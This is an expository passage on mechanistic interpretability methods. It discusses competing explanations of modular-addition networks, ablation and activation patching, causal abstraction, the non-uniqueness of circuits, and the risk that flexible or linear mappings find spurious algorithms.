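The verb "doubles" in the Pizza account was partly a filler term. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and established that a layer of neurons doubles the angle, but they did not explain how the layer does it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out this gap and explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

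### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour dial, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are 3, 7 and 11. Those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, so only 7 leaves both remainders.

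The sets are looser in the networks. Each neuron responds when the answer is in a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the answer is where the groups overlap. McCracken and colleagues prove that this takes few frequencies. Five random frequencies on a dial of 59, or nine on a dial of 5,900, are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score.

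They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that follow the same search procedure but store their lists differently. On this comparison, Clock and Pizza could still be two different activities that fit the same general description.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock method does not arise in practice. They examined the first layer of neurons in hundreds of networks, and also looked at a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped neurons by frequency. In the published Clock network, more than 99% of the variation in one group's inputs lay on a flat disc, the same shape that averaging produces.

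This is good evidence that the first layer of a supposed Clock network is mostly averaging, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network do exactly the same thing. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two earlier measurements, neither always separated networks with fixed attention from those with normal attention, but gradient symmetricity still differed considerably between the groups. With normal attention, a few neurons responded directly to the sum a + b, as the Clock method requires. The disc also does not explain why the original Clock network, cut down to a single circle, was as accurate for numbers far apart as for numbers close together.

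Whether there are two activities or one therefore depends partly on how specific the verb is, as with "moving" and "transcribing". "Narrowing down the answer" describes all these networks, while "averaging" describes those with fixed attention well and the others less well. Zhong and colleagues also found networks in between when they increased attention gradually, so the underlying difference may be one of degree. The specific verb is still useful for predicting which sums a network will get wrong if someone removes most of the circles.

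### Swapping and removing

Removing circles is an example of *ablation*, in which researchers set an internal value to zero or replace it with an average or random value. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. Ablation shows whether a part matters, while patching can also test a claim about what the part does, because researchers can use the claim to predict what the network should answer after the change.

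*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. Given two squares followed by a circle and a star, the network should answer "no", since only the first pair matches. Suppose a researcher then replaces the value for the second comparison with the value from a run in which the second pair matched. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to "yes".

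If the network responds to such swaps as the algorithm predicts, researchers call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network. They usually report the percentage of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly.

Ablation can mislead when other parts compensate. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that "backup" attention heads take over when researchers remove the heads that normally do a job. The network's answer may then hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed heads did nothing. The same problem arises with a spare kidney or a backup gene. A researcher who studies the network after the removal may also credit the backup heads with work they do not normally do.

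The results also depend on the method of removal. In one of the paper's own studies, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. One likely reason is that a neuron may never normally take the value zero, so the network's response to it reveals little about how the network normally operates.

Researchers can guard against compensation by disabling parts in combination, because a disabled backup cannot take over. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra part, reaching 16,384 for 14 attention heads.

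### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these rule out all but one explanation. They used a network small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

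They tried two common strategies:

- *Find the parts, then interpret them.* They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that compute the function perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed 535.8 different interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all.
- *Choose an algorithm, then look for it.* They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons that passed every swap. Both algorithms had perfect matches.

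As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation by the first strategy, and under 2% had exactly one match by the second.

Some of this excess arises because the task has only four basic inputs, which leaves few cases where rival explanations could conflict. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four functions. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

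Another problem with the first strategy is that it tests circuits in isolation. A subnetwork that gives the right answers in this test can compute the function, but this does not show that it does so while the rest of the network is running. In Kaiser's terms, the test establishes an ability, and an ability is not a component of a mechanism. The 85 circuits therefore needn't be 85 things the network is doing. This objection does not apply to the 159 matches, which Méloux and colleagues tested inside the whole network.

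Language models are too large for such a complete search, but they show similar problems:

- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain small groups of neurons in language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.
- *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the prompts can change which circuit researchers find.
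- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary between examples of the same task.

### When the mapping does the work

To test an algorithm by swapping, researchers need a *mapping* between its steps and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output.

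A layer that keeps all the information about the input also contains, in scrambled form, the information needed to compute any step of any algorithm. A flexible enough mapping between the network and an algorithm can compute the step itself, then put the network into a state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Hilary Putnam and John Searle earlier raised a similar worry about computation in general. If any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object can count as running almost any program.

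Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". With complicated mappings, an algorithm for this task predicted the results of 100% of swaps in untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task. However, the mappings failed when the test sentences contained names they had not been trained on.

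One reply is to restrict the mapping. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which kinds of mapping one allows. For the task with pairs of objects, they report that a simple rotation of the activations was enough to find the expected algorithm. Rotations are *linear*, meaning that they only add up multiples of the original values. One reason to prefer linear mappings is that a layer of neurons also starts by adding up multiples of its inputs, so it can easily use information stored in this form. In the experiment with names, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. But some small networks store sequences non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss this.

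Linear mappings can also find things that are not there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding to a language model a neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A direction elsewhere in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the useless neuron is at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the direction for number is at −1 for singular. A linear mapping can pick out the diagonal between the two. If a researcher copies the value along this diagonal from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the swap adds half of the gender difference of 6 to number. Number moves from −1 to +2, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

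Running the model without any swap would catch this extreme case, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", which an algorithm that used gender would get wrong. This check can't detect a false algorithm that gives the same answers as the true one. The paper also reports such features in real models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. To rule them out, researchers need evidence that the model itself connects the two directions when nobody intervenes.

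### Choosing between explanations

If several explanations pass the same tests, researchers can choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think each network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour, propose judging explanations by *explanatory virtues*, such as being simple and unifying different cases. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data in this way. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation.

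The virtues can also conflict. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm unifies more networks than the Pizza method, but the Pizza formula predicts one network's scores more precisely. A simple explanation can also be false, since training does not always produce the simplest solution. Simplicity is a sensible guide to what to test next, but weak evidence about what a given network does.

Another reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which seem to describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Accepting several is reasonable when they agree about every case that matters, but it is riskier when the goal is to know how a network will behave on new inputs, because explanations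 that agreed on earlier inputs may differ on new ones.

Researchers can also make weaker claims, which don't require the explanation to be unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when a limited number of experiments can settle a claim about a mechanism. Roughly, they can if every mechanism that would make the claim false would also give noticeably different results. The smaller the difference, the more experiments are needed. In one example, two systems had identical outputs, so testing outputs could not tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

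He and colleagues confirmed that networks with equal accuracy can differ internally. Thirty networks learned to track perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, but the smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They then certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim is that some group of at most three attention heads is enough to carry a piece of information. Such a claim can be true even if several different groups are each enough.

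This is the most encouraging result so far, but such claims are about which parts carry information, not what the parts do with it. The same approach could work for activities if each proposed verb ruled out some result that rival verbs allow. "Averaging" does this for modular addition, because it implies that a network with only one circle will fail when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle.
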